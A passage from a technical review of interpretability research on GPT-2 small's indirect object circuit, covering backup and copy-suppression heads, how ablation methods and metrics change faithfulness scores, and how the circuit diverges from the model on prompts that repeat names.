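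Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model by its activations, its gradients and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the Name Movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the Name Movers are removed.

Given a random Backup head and a random other head, this method ranks the Backup head higher 94% of the time. The best score that Gong and colleagues computed on the intact model does so 67% of the time, and ordinary single-head ablation does so 60% of the time. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage. The method then ranked the Backup heads slightly worse than chance, at 40%. This suggests that the Backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the Name Movers.

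### Copy suppression in head 10.7

A head that lowers the logit of the right answer seems to make the model worse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 does something useful on ordinary text. They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
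2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more probable.

In the indirect object task, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the text. Head 10.7 suppresses this prediction because it copies an earlier word, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends more to that token than to any other. These calculations use simplified inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on web text. To isolate copy suppression, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of an attended word, and only for words that the model was already predicting strongly.

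The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predicted probabilities. This is good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role, but the figure falls to 45% when the effect is measured by the absolute change in the model's loss. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which do not have this role. A stricter version, in which the head's attention could depend only on which words the model was predicting, preserved 25%, or 61% after adjustments for related words and for differences between tokens.

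Copy suppression explains part of the compensation for the Name Movers, because the Negative Name Movers have less to suppress if nothing has copied "Mary". McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' input to the Negative Name Movers with values from ABC prompts, and both heads almost stopped attending more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The remaining difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

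When the Name Movers were ablated, the two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the total change in what later heads write directly towards the answer. This part of the compensation requires no reserve mechanism, because these two heads normally suppress the answer and do so less after the ablation.

When the Name Movers copy a name, the Negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit. The weights suggest that the Backup heads attend to it less, and they raise the logit of a name they attend to. Ablating the Name Movers should therefore make the Negative heads lower Mary's logit less and the Backup heads raise it more.

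Less is known about what the Backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues edited the Name Movers' output to remove the direction that directly raises Mary's logit, and most Backup heads barely changed. These heads must be responding to something else that the Name Movers write, but the study did not identify it.

### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and ablated whole attention layers. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

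The model's developers trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2 small, but the 2022 guess now has little support as a general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues also described two simple mechanisms that can make an ablation look harmless. Suppose an early component adds 3 points to a logit.

- With erasure, a later component subtracts the same 3 points. The total is 0 before the ablation and 0 after it, because there is nothing left to subtract.
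- With self-repair in the narrow sense, a later component adds nothing until the early one fails, then adds 3 points itself. The total is 3 before and 3 after.

The ablation has no effect in either case, but only the second model has a backup. In real models, erasure is usually partial. If the later component subtracts only 70% of the signal, removing the early one causes a drop of 0.9 points instead of 3.

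Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. For many late heads, later components offset part of the damage, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

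Rushing and Nanda found that the normalising step before the logits is one of the things that compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15. Without the head, the residual stream is slightly smaller, so the normalising step might scale up what remains by 2%. The remaining 14.5 then becomes 14.79, and the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. They estimated that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

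Rescaling matters less for the indirect object task, where researchers measure a difference between two logits. If the head contributes 0.5 to a difference of 3.5, removing it leaves 3.0, which the same rescaling raises to 3.06, so the difference still falls by 0.44. Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling explains why the Backup heads become important by keeping the normalisation at its original scale. The heads retained about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, so rescaling can't be the main reason.

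Another cause is that a few MLP neurons, which partly erase what earlier heads write, erase less when a head is removed. The neurons that account for most of this effect vary between prompts, and many others change slightly in ways that cancel out.

Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether the Backup heads are a separate type. On general text, some of them copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names when their input is replaced with the residual stream that the Name Movers read. Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative hypothesis in which many heads can copy names. The earliest head to detect that a name is needed copies it, and its output signals to later heads that this has been done. If the Name Movers are removed, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head responds to it. Rushing and Nanda note evidence against this hypothesis for other parts of the circuit.

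### A linear response to the Name Movers' signal

The studies so far mostly compared a model with a component working and with it disabled, which can't show what happens in between. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the upstream signal in steps. They argue that self-repair does have a single main explanation, a fixed link between components that is active before any ablation.

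Their method uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers. On this task, the two prompts come from the same template with the names exchanged, so the answer is "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. Let a be a Name Mover's output on the original prompt and a′ its output on the partner prompt. The experimenters replace the output with

a(λ) = ½(1 + λ)a + ½(1 − λ)a′.

At λ = 1, the Name Mover Head produces its normal output. At λ = 0, its output is halfway between its outputs on the two prompts and no longer favours either answer. At λ = −1, it produces the output for the wrong name.

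They then measure what a later head contributes to the right answer at each value of λ. To do so, they replace that head's output with its output on the partner prompt, where they have altered the Name Movers to the same degree, and record how much the logit difference falls. According to their law, the contribution is

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the Name Movers' signal and γ measures how strongly the head responds to it. A head with a positive γ passes the signal on. A head with a negative γ works against it.

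The table compares an example head, which has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, to an imaginary reserve head that switches on when λ drops below 0.25.

| λ | Head that follows the law | Head that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 (reversed signal) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both heads change from opposing the right answer at λ = 1 to supporting it at λ = 0, but they differ at λ = 0.5. There, the head that follows the law has already changed by half the full amount, because the signal that held it back is half as strong. A researcher who compares only λ = 1 and λ = 0 would miss this difference and might call both heads backups.

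Ahmad and colleagues developed the method on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the task of judging statements as true or false. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal. The slope was negative for 52 of those and positive for 16.

### The test on GPT-2 small

One experiment on the indirect object task altered Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, with 300 prompt pairs at each step. The third Name Mover, 10.0, was one of ten later heads left free to respond. A line was fitted for each head at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested at λ = 0.5 and −0.5.

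| Head | Role in the 2022 circuit | γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup, favours the subject | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup, copies both names | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup, copies both names | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup, like a Name Mover | −0.018 | Yes |
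| 10.6 | Backup, like a Name Mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup, like a Name Mover | −0.004 | No |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven have a negative slope. Of the 40 averages at the untested steps, 38 were within two standard errors of the predicted line. Both exceptions were for head 10.7, which has by far the steepest slope.

Ahmad and colleagues list head 11.6 as a Backup Name Mover, but it is not among the eight Backup Name Movers in the 2022 paper or elsewhere in the 26-head circuit. Its slope is steeper than those of four of those eight heads.

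Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 11.10 don't follow the law. The slopes for 10.1 and 10.6 are too small to distinguish from zero. The response of 11.10 is nonlinear because the head receives much of the Name Movers' signal through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues altered 10.7 together with the two Name Movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

Heads whose query weights more closely match what the Name Movers write tend to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten heads. The relationship does not hold for key or value weights. This supports McDougall and colleagues' account, in which the Name Movers change where later heads attend.

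The experiment may also help explain why self-repair looks so noisy under ablation. For the typical prompt pair, mean ablation puts both Name Movers close to λ = 0. But for 40% of pairs, it moves head 9.6 outside the range from −1 to 1, beyond which the law no longer reliably holds. The same ablation therefore changes the signal by very different amounts on different prompts.

The count of seven is less certain than the general pattern. When Ahmad and colleagues choose reference values the way they did for the larger models, all ten heads pass, but the predictions are less accurate. If they leave out the normal model at λ = 1, two of the later heads no longer pass, and head 8.10 passes even though it comes too early to receive the Name Movers' signal. The test at intermediate steps shows only that the response is smooth. In the four larger models, a gentle curve predicted those steps better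 than a straight line.

### Reserve heads or released opposition

There is strong evidence that head 10.7 shows released opposition, which doesn't require a separate mechanism to switch on when the Name Movers fail. The head suppresses copied words on ordinary text, its weights suit that role, and it responds to even a partial change in the Name Movers' signal.

Head 10.7 also contributes the most to the result of the 2026 test. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 removes the signal and changes each head's contribution by the size of its slope. By that measure, 10.7 provides about 68% of the combined change in the ten heads, and the six Backup heads among them provide about 20%. These shares are rough, because the effect of one head can pass through another. McDougall and colleagues' lower figure of 39% for both Negative heads counts only what heads write directly to the output after the Name Movers are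 ablated.

The Backup heads are harder to classify. Gong and colleagues call them dormant, and two of their results show that these heads compensate for the loss of the Name Movers. Ablating the Name Movers raised the Backup heads' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Then freezing the Backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57.

But the group contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so it was already active in the normal model. Its contribution also grew step by step as Gong and colleagues removed more Name Movers. Both findings fit a group of heads that already help a little and that the Name Movers hold back, rather than a reserve that stays off until the Name Movers fail completely.

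A head can fit the linear law perfectly and still be a reserve that takes over gradually as the signal weakens. For example, a head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the normal model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. A negative slope therefore shows that the Name Movers reduce a head's contribution, but it does not show that the head normally opposes the right answer.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over 300 pairs. Such an average could also look like a straight line if a head switched on abruptly, but at a different value of λ on each prompt. The results therefore rule out a switch with the same threshold on every prompt, but not one whose threshold varies.

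The heads that most resemble replacements also provide the weakest support for the law. Of the four that behave like Name Movers, 9.0 is in the same layer as the altered heads and can't respond to them, 10.1 and 10.6 show no measurable slope in the main analysis, and 10.10 has a very small one. This may be because head 10.0 was still working, or because the altered Name Movers still write a mixture of both names at λ = 0, which may be enough to suppress the Backup heads. Testing individual prompts at intermediate steps, with all three Name Movers altered, would help distinguish a gradual takeover from an abrupt one.

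For now, the Negative heads' response to ablating the Name Mover Heads is explained well by a drop in their opposition. The Backup heads replace part of the lost Name Mover output, but they probably do this by responding gradually as the signal from the Name Mover Heads weakens, without a special mechanism for detecting damage.

### Consequences for the circuit's completeness

If the Backup heads acted only after an ablation, a circuit without them could still fully describe how the normal model chooses "Mary". It would fail only to predict what the model does after an ablation. The circuit would still be incomplete under the 2022 criterion, which compares the circuit with the model after removing heads from both.

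If the Name Movers suppress later heads on every prompt, those connections are part of the model's normal computation, and a description that omits them is incomplete even if nobody ablates anything. Wang and colleagues included the Negative and Backup heads and knew that the later heads depend on the earlier ones, but they could not explain how the Name Movers influence those heads. Most of the gap here is therefore a missing explanation of the connections between known heads, though 11.6 suggests that the list of heads also has small gaps.

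To measure part of what the circuit is missing, Gong and colleagues ablated the Name Movers in both the model and the circuit and compared how far each one's logit difference fell. The gap between the two falls was 0.47 without the Backup heads, 0.30 with the eight Backup heads identified in 2022, 0.24 with the eight heads that their own method ranked highest, and 0.50 with eight random heads.

Adding the right heads clearly helps, but the new selection's advantage over the old one is small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.03 in each figure. Selecting heads only by how much they matter after the ablation left an even smaller gap, 0.18. But the effect of ablating those heads together with the Name Movers was much less similar to the effect of ablating the documented Backup heads, as measured by the change in the model's output. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a method has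 found the heads that normally compensate.

These gaps are also far smaller than the 3.09 found by the 2022 greedy search, which singled out sets containing Induction and Previous Token Heads. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that other components don't seem to compensate for these types of head. Self-repair among the name-copying heads therefore probably explains little of the largest known gap, which more likely involves how the model detects the repeated name.

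## How the faithfulness score changes with ablation and metric

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness at 87% under one particular test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test of the same circuit, preserved only about half of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on the experiment rather than the circuit. They re-tested the indirect object circuit and two published circuits in other models, and found that seemingly minor changes to the test could raise the score above 100% or lower it below the published figure.

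### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six.

| Choice | Options | The 2022 faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons | Heads |
| Component: what to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
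| Value: what to insert | Zero, noise, a mean, the value from another prompt | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions: where to replace it | Every position, or only those outside the circuit | Positions outside the circuit |
| Direction: which run to change | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Set: which components to change | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

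The criterion for success depends on whether the experimenter damages or restores components, and on which components. Wang and colleagues damaged everything outside the circuit, so in their test a good circuit keeps the model's performance intact. An experimenter can also run a corrupted prompt and restore only the circuit's components to their clean values, in which case a good circuit brings the performance back.

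Both tests compare the circuit with the full model, but the second can be more lenient. Once the experimenter restores a head's clean output, every later component can receive it, including those the circuit doesn't connect to that head, so clean information reaches the answer through edges outside the circuit. Replacing all of those edges in a normal run prevents this.

The second row of the table shows a mismatch in the 2022 work. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by testing connections and presented it as a diagram of connections between heads, but they measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads, which left the connections within the circuit untested.

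### Effects on the indirect object circuit

Miller and colleagues measured the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. At 100%, the difference between the recipient's logit and the subject's is the same in the circuit as in the model. Above 100% it is larger in the circuit, and below 0% the circuit gives the subject the higher logit.

They first corrected the mismatch by ablating edges instead of nodes, which raised the score substantially. When they also kept to the token positions in the 2022 account, the median score was well over 100%. They found this concerning because this version of the test best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

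A score above 100% counts against the circuit as a description of the model, even though the circuit does the task better. The missing connections together normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The Negative Name Movers are a plausible source of the excess. They suppress "Mary" largely in response to the Name Movers, but the 2022 account includes no connection from the Name Movers to them. A test that keeps only the connections in that account would weaken this response, so the Negative Name Movers would suppress "Mary" less than in the full model. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

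This result seems to conflict with the result of causal scrubbing, which also cut connections between the circuit's heads. The replacement prompts may partly explain the difference, because the scrubbing test used prompts that repeated a name, whereas Miller and colleagues used ABC prompts.

Resampling the inserted value from an ABC prompt gave lower scores than averaging over ABC prompts. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001 on a t-test) but not for edge ablation. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions in the 2022 account, also consistently lowered the score.

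When they kept the original method, with mean ablation of nodes at specific positions, the score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over seven prompts still partly reflects the particular names in them, and an average over one prompt would be the same as a resample, so it is unsurprising that enlarging the reference set has the same effect as switching from resampling to averaging. With a very large reference set, the circuit would probably score higher than the 87%.

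The circuit also scored higher on BABA prompts, where the subject comes first, than on ABBA prompts. The same pattern appears with circuits that researchers found automatically. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a method that uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance produced one circuit from ABBA prompts and another from BABA prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA |
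|---|---|---|
| ABBA | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| BABA | −0.25 | 0.12 |

All four scores are far below 1, so neither circuit works well. Both scored higher on BABA prompts, even the one derived from ABBA prompts. The difference between the two name orders therefore isn't specific to the 26 heads identified in 2022, and an overall score depends on the mix of prompts.

### Averages and single prompts

Even with the ablation fixed, there are two ways to turn many logit differences into one percentage. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average them. An invented example with two prompts shows how much the results can differ.

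| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts where the model barely prefers either name. If the model's difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000% on that prompt. The first method avoids this because such a prompt adds almost nothing to the model's total. It is the better measure for claims about the average strength of the preference, but it lets errors on different prompts cancel, as they do in the table.

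The scores for single prompts varied widely in Miller and colleagues' tests. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because of division by very small numbers. Such division less easily explains the spread in the middle half of the prompts, which was up to 50 percentage points wide. On a prompt where the model's logit difference is 3.5, 50 points correspond to a difference of 1.75.

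Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have a low spread as well as a good average. If the spread is high, a search for the circuit may have selected components whose very high and very low scores happen to balance. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

### A small model with a known circuit

These differences could be measurement error if the model had one true circuit that every method approximated. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on tiny transformers whose workings are known exactly, because a compiler called Tracr produced their weights from short programs.

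One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. It has two layers with one attention head each, but it doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. The remaining parts are the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output.

The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the second head. The program shows that the head uses this edge only to get the code for each character's position. That code is the same for every input because it doesn't depend on which character is in the position.

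- Under resample ablation, the experimenter replaces the position codes with those from another input, which are identical. Nothing changes, so the edge doesn't belong to the circuit.
- Under zero ablation, the experimenter deletes the position codes. The model fails, so the edge does belong to the circuit.

The disagreement had already affected a comparison of search algorithms. Earlier researchers had graded three algorithms against the circuit with the edge. All three used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the circuit without the edge, all three recovered it perfectly.

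This example shows that the circuit can depend on the ablation even when researchers know everything about the model. They must first decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. The example is less useful for understanding the gap between mean and resample ablation, which matters more for the indirect object circuit. Averaging identical position codes gives the same code, so mean ablation would preserve it, as resampling does.

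### Whether some choices fit the claim better

Miller and colleagues conclude that the prompts and the ablation both help define a task, because the ablation determines which information the circuit receives without having to compute it, such as whether the next word should be a name.

The scores may vary only because some of the tests are wrong for the claim. Miller and colleagues accept this for two of the choices. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should keep to them. This rules out the test that produced the 87%.

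But following it does not make the circuit faithful, since the better-matched test gives a median faithfulness score well above 100%. Wang and colleagues also counted a connection between two heads as direct even if it passed through an MLP, so anyone who converts their diagram into a list of edges for a graph with separate MLPs must still decide which MLP connections to include.

Which value to insert depends on the claim being tested, and the 2022 paper doesn't state its claim precisely enough to settle the choice. Resampling is the natural test of the claim that the heads outside the circuit are irrelevant to choosing a name, as Chan and colleagues argued. An average is reasonable for testing the weaker claim that the 26 heads can choose the right name against a neutral background. The circuit does worse on the first claim than on the second.

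Later papers take different approaches. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation, arguing that it gives much more complete circuits than activation patching and that using averages reduces faithfulness only modestly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead tests each fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in two directions, without assuming that one circuit will work under every method.

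The inserted value seems to matter more when the experimenter replaces more of the model. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits validated with values from corrupted prompts sometimes failed completely under mean ablation. One 64-edge circuit for completing programmers' documentation fell to zero accuracy, while a 512-edge circuit for the same task in another model kept 92%. Circuits that withstood a change of ablation method generally contained most of the model's edges. Small circuits are the easiest to understand, but testing one requires replacing most of the model's activity with values the experimenter chooses.

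### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson argue that one choice of replacement value is better than the rest for measuring a component's importance. They say a replacement can do damage by deletion, which removes information the model needs, or by spoofing, which adds false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give it contradictory signals that did not occur in training.

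Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 100% on one prompt and "John" a probability of 100% on another, and only one head carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Without that information, a sensible prediction would give each name 50%. If the experimenter instead inserts the head's output from the other prompt, the model gives the wrong name 100%. Inserting false information in this way is called spoofing, and it does more damage than removing the head's information alone.

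To measure damage, Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the ablation:

KL = Σ<sub>t</sub> p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)).

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability after the ablation. The result is zero if p and q are equal for every token. In the example, the result is log 2, or about 0.69, if the ablated model gives each name a 50% chance, and infinite if it gives the wrong name a probability of 1.

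Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the average KL divergence over the task. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the ideal constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over its possible values, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best single value.

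For the median head or MLP on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the excess damage under the other methods to spoofing. For the 18% figure, they resampled from prompts with any template, so the replacement could come from a sentence with a different structure. When they instead took it from a matching prompt with three new names, much like the ABC prompts of 2022, optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as resampling for the median component. Choosing the other prompt carefully therefore avoids most of the spoofing under resampling, at least when components are ablated one at a time.

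The ablation method also changes how good the 2022 circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found had a loss 29% lower than the 2022 circuit's. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the 2022 one had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because careful manual work had presumably found the important components. Using this argument to judge the 2022 circuit is partly circular, because it assumes that the circuit is good.

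Li and Janson used random circuits of 400 to 500 edges to test whether fitted constants could make any circuit look good, as further training would. Even with fitted constants, these circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit from their search. The constants may make a circuit look somewhat better, but they cannot produce the behaviour by themselves.

### The 2022 circuit measured again

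Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the original 26 heads at their original positions, with every MLP running, under three of these values. They also corrected the score for what the model can do without a circuit. Let m<sub>C</sub> be the circuit's mean logit difference, m<sub>M</sub> the full model's, and m<sub>∅</sub> the result when nothing belongs to the circuit and the experimenter replaces everything that the test can replace. Normalised faithfulness is

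F = (m<sub>C</sub> − m<sub>∅</sub>) / (m<sub>M</sub> − m<sub>∅</sub>).

The normalised score is 1 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit. If the circuit's value were 2.9, the full model's 3.5 and the empty circuit's 0.5, the uncorrected score would be 2.9/3.5, or 0.83, and the normalised score would be 2.4/3.0, or 0.80. Subtracting the empty circuit's value prevents a circuit from getting credit for a preference that remains without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula with mean ablation.

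| Value inserted for the other heads | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Mean over ABC prompts | 0.956 |
| Output on one ABC prompt | 0.644 |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 |

The first figure is higher than the 87% reported in 2022, and a larger reference set is a likelier explanation than the normalisation. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 ABC prompts, apparently for each template, and Miller and colleagues had found that the score rises with this number. The normalisation probably made little difference. Only attention heads can move information about the names to the end of the prompt, so when all of them are replaced by averages over ABC prompts, the model has no information at that position about which name is the recipient. m<sub>∅</sub> should therefore be close to zero, and the correction should change the score little.

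The second figure isolates the effect of resampling, because the heads, positions and model stayed the same. Replacing the averages with the values from a single prompt lowered the score by 0.31. Resampling alone could explain much of the gap between the original 87% and the roughly 50% under causal scrubbing.

The three names in the replacement prompts were chosen without regard to Mary and John, so the values from those prompts should not, on average, directly favour either name. More likely, they interfere with the circuit, for example by changing where the Name Movers attend. This means that the 26 heads depend on what the other heads are doing.

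The optimal constants gave a lower score than the averages. This is possible because the constants minimise the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, whereas F measures only the gap between two names. The averages also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues used a separate average for each template and position but only one optimal constant per component, shared by all positions. The averages could therefore preserve information about the sentence's structure that a single constant could not.

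All three figures measure the average preference, so they are weak evidence of whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model on a particular prompt, especially when the model is wrong.

Some findings about the circuit depend much less on the value inserted during ablation. Gong and colleagues searched for the Backup Name Movers by ranking heads by how much more they matter once the Name Movers are removed. They repeated the search with zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise, and a random Backup head ranked above a random other head 94% to 97% of the time. When they ablated each head without first removing the Name Movers, the figure varied from 60% to 75%. The identity of the Backup heads is therefore better established than any single faithfulness score.

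### Comparisons with the model and with random circuits

Researchers also need to know what faithfulness score is good enough. Shi and colleagues addressed this with statistical tests. The indirect object identification circuit failed the three strict tests, for equivalence, independence and minimality, and they reported how badly it failed each.

To count as equivalent to the model, the circuit had to outscore it on half of the prompts, within ten percentage points. The indirect object circuit did so on 24%, which was closer than the other three circuits from trained models, at 3% to 10%.

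Miller and colleagues' median was well over 100%, which suggests that the circuit outscores the model on most prompts. The 24% is compatible with this result because the two groups ablated differently. Both kept the circuit's edges and replaced the rest, but Shi and colleagues followed an existing set-up that resamples values and ablates at all token positions. Miller and colleagues had associated both choices with lower scores, so whether the circuit appears too strong or too weak depends on the test.

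The independence test measured how strongly the damaged model's scores were related to the original model's, then repeated the measurement with the scores shuffled at random. Only about 1% of the shuffles produced a relationship as strong. This shows that some information about the task survives outside the circuit, but not that there is much of it.

To test minimality, they removed the circuit's edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges with little effect on faithfulness, compared with about 50% for another GPT-2 small circuit, which predicts a year later than a given one. As they removed more edges from the indirect object circuit, its faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, which they attribute to components such as the Negative Name Movers.

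Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with random circuits in two more flexible tests. They measured faithfulness by the squared gap between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt, so that errors on different prompts could not cancel. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even a random circuit that large tends to miss some important edges, and missing a few can break the computation. This is good evidence that the 2022 circuit contains edges the model needs for this task.

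The last test compared removing the circuit with removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing the circuit did more damage, both when the random edges came from the whole model and when they came only from outside the circuit. But when Shi and colleagues removed larger and larger random circuits, replacing the values in the entire model with those from ABC-like prompts did less damage than replacing only the values in the circuit.

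Replacing only the circuit can do more damage than replacing everything because damage is the squared distance from the original score. Suppose the model scores 3.5 on a prompt. Replacing everything might bring the score to 0, which is a damage of 12.25. Replacing only the circuit might leave other components that favour the subject and bring the score to −1, which is a damage of 20.25. With zero ablation, this anomaly disappeared, and removing the circuit looked less and less exceptional as the random circuits used for comparison grew. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, particularly when the replacement values come from other prompts.

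## Prompts and errors on which the circuit departs from the model

A circuit with a good average faithfulness score can still behave differently from GPT-2 small on other wordings of the task, or on the few prompts where the model predicts the wrong name.

### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that GPT-2 small makes more errors when a prompt repeats both names, but they did not run the circuit on such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the circuit with the model on two kinds of prompt that repeat the recipient's name. The subject appears twice in both kinds, while the recipient appears twice in DoubleIO prompts and three times in TripleIO prompts. For example, "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was in a good mood. John gave a drink to" is a DoubleIO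 prompt, and another sentence naming Mary would make it a TripleIO prompt.

The three-step procedure gives no answer on either kind, and a variant that kept the less frequent name would answer "John" on TripleIO prompts.

| Prompts | Mentions of recipient and subject | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | 1 and 2 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
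| DoubleIO | 2 and 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 3 and 2 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model's preference for the recipient weakens with each extra mention of the recipient, falling to about a third of its original size on TripleIO prompts, but the circuit's preference barely changes. The circuit does the task much better than the model on these prompts, so it describes the model poorly there.

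Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 Hacking. In the full model, the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads run at every position, so they can detect the repetition at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John". The 2022 circuit includes these heads only at S2, the second "John", and the test replaces their output everywhere else. The S-Inhibition Heads therefore receive a signal only about the repetition of "John", and they steer the Name Movers towards "Mary" as usual. Nainani and colleagues traced this effect through Duplicate Token Head 3.0, Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

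To run the circuit, an experimenter must specify which token is S2, which requires knowing who the subject is. On the base task this adds no information, because only one name is repeated. On the new prompts two names are repeated, and specifying S2 identifies which one the circuit should reject. S2 Hacking therefore explains why the circuit succeeds, but not why the full model still favors Mary when its detectors can respond to both names. One possible reason is that the second "John" is closer to the end of the prompt, but these scores don't show whether that matters.

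Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new prompts. Both new circuits reused all the heads in the base circuit. The base circuit had 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130. The reported edge overlaps of 92% and 85% match 110/120 and 110/130, so the new circuits appear to keep every original edge and add 10 or 20 more. The researchers say the circuit generalises because it keeps the same heads, with some extra inputs.

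The reuse is good evidence that GPT-2 small does not use a separate mechanism when both names repeat. But it doesn't make the 2022 circuit faithful on these prompts, because that circuit lacks the added edges. The 85% overlap also weights every edge equally, so it doesn't measure how much the missing 15% contribute to the answer.

### The same heads with different inputs

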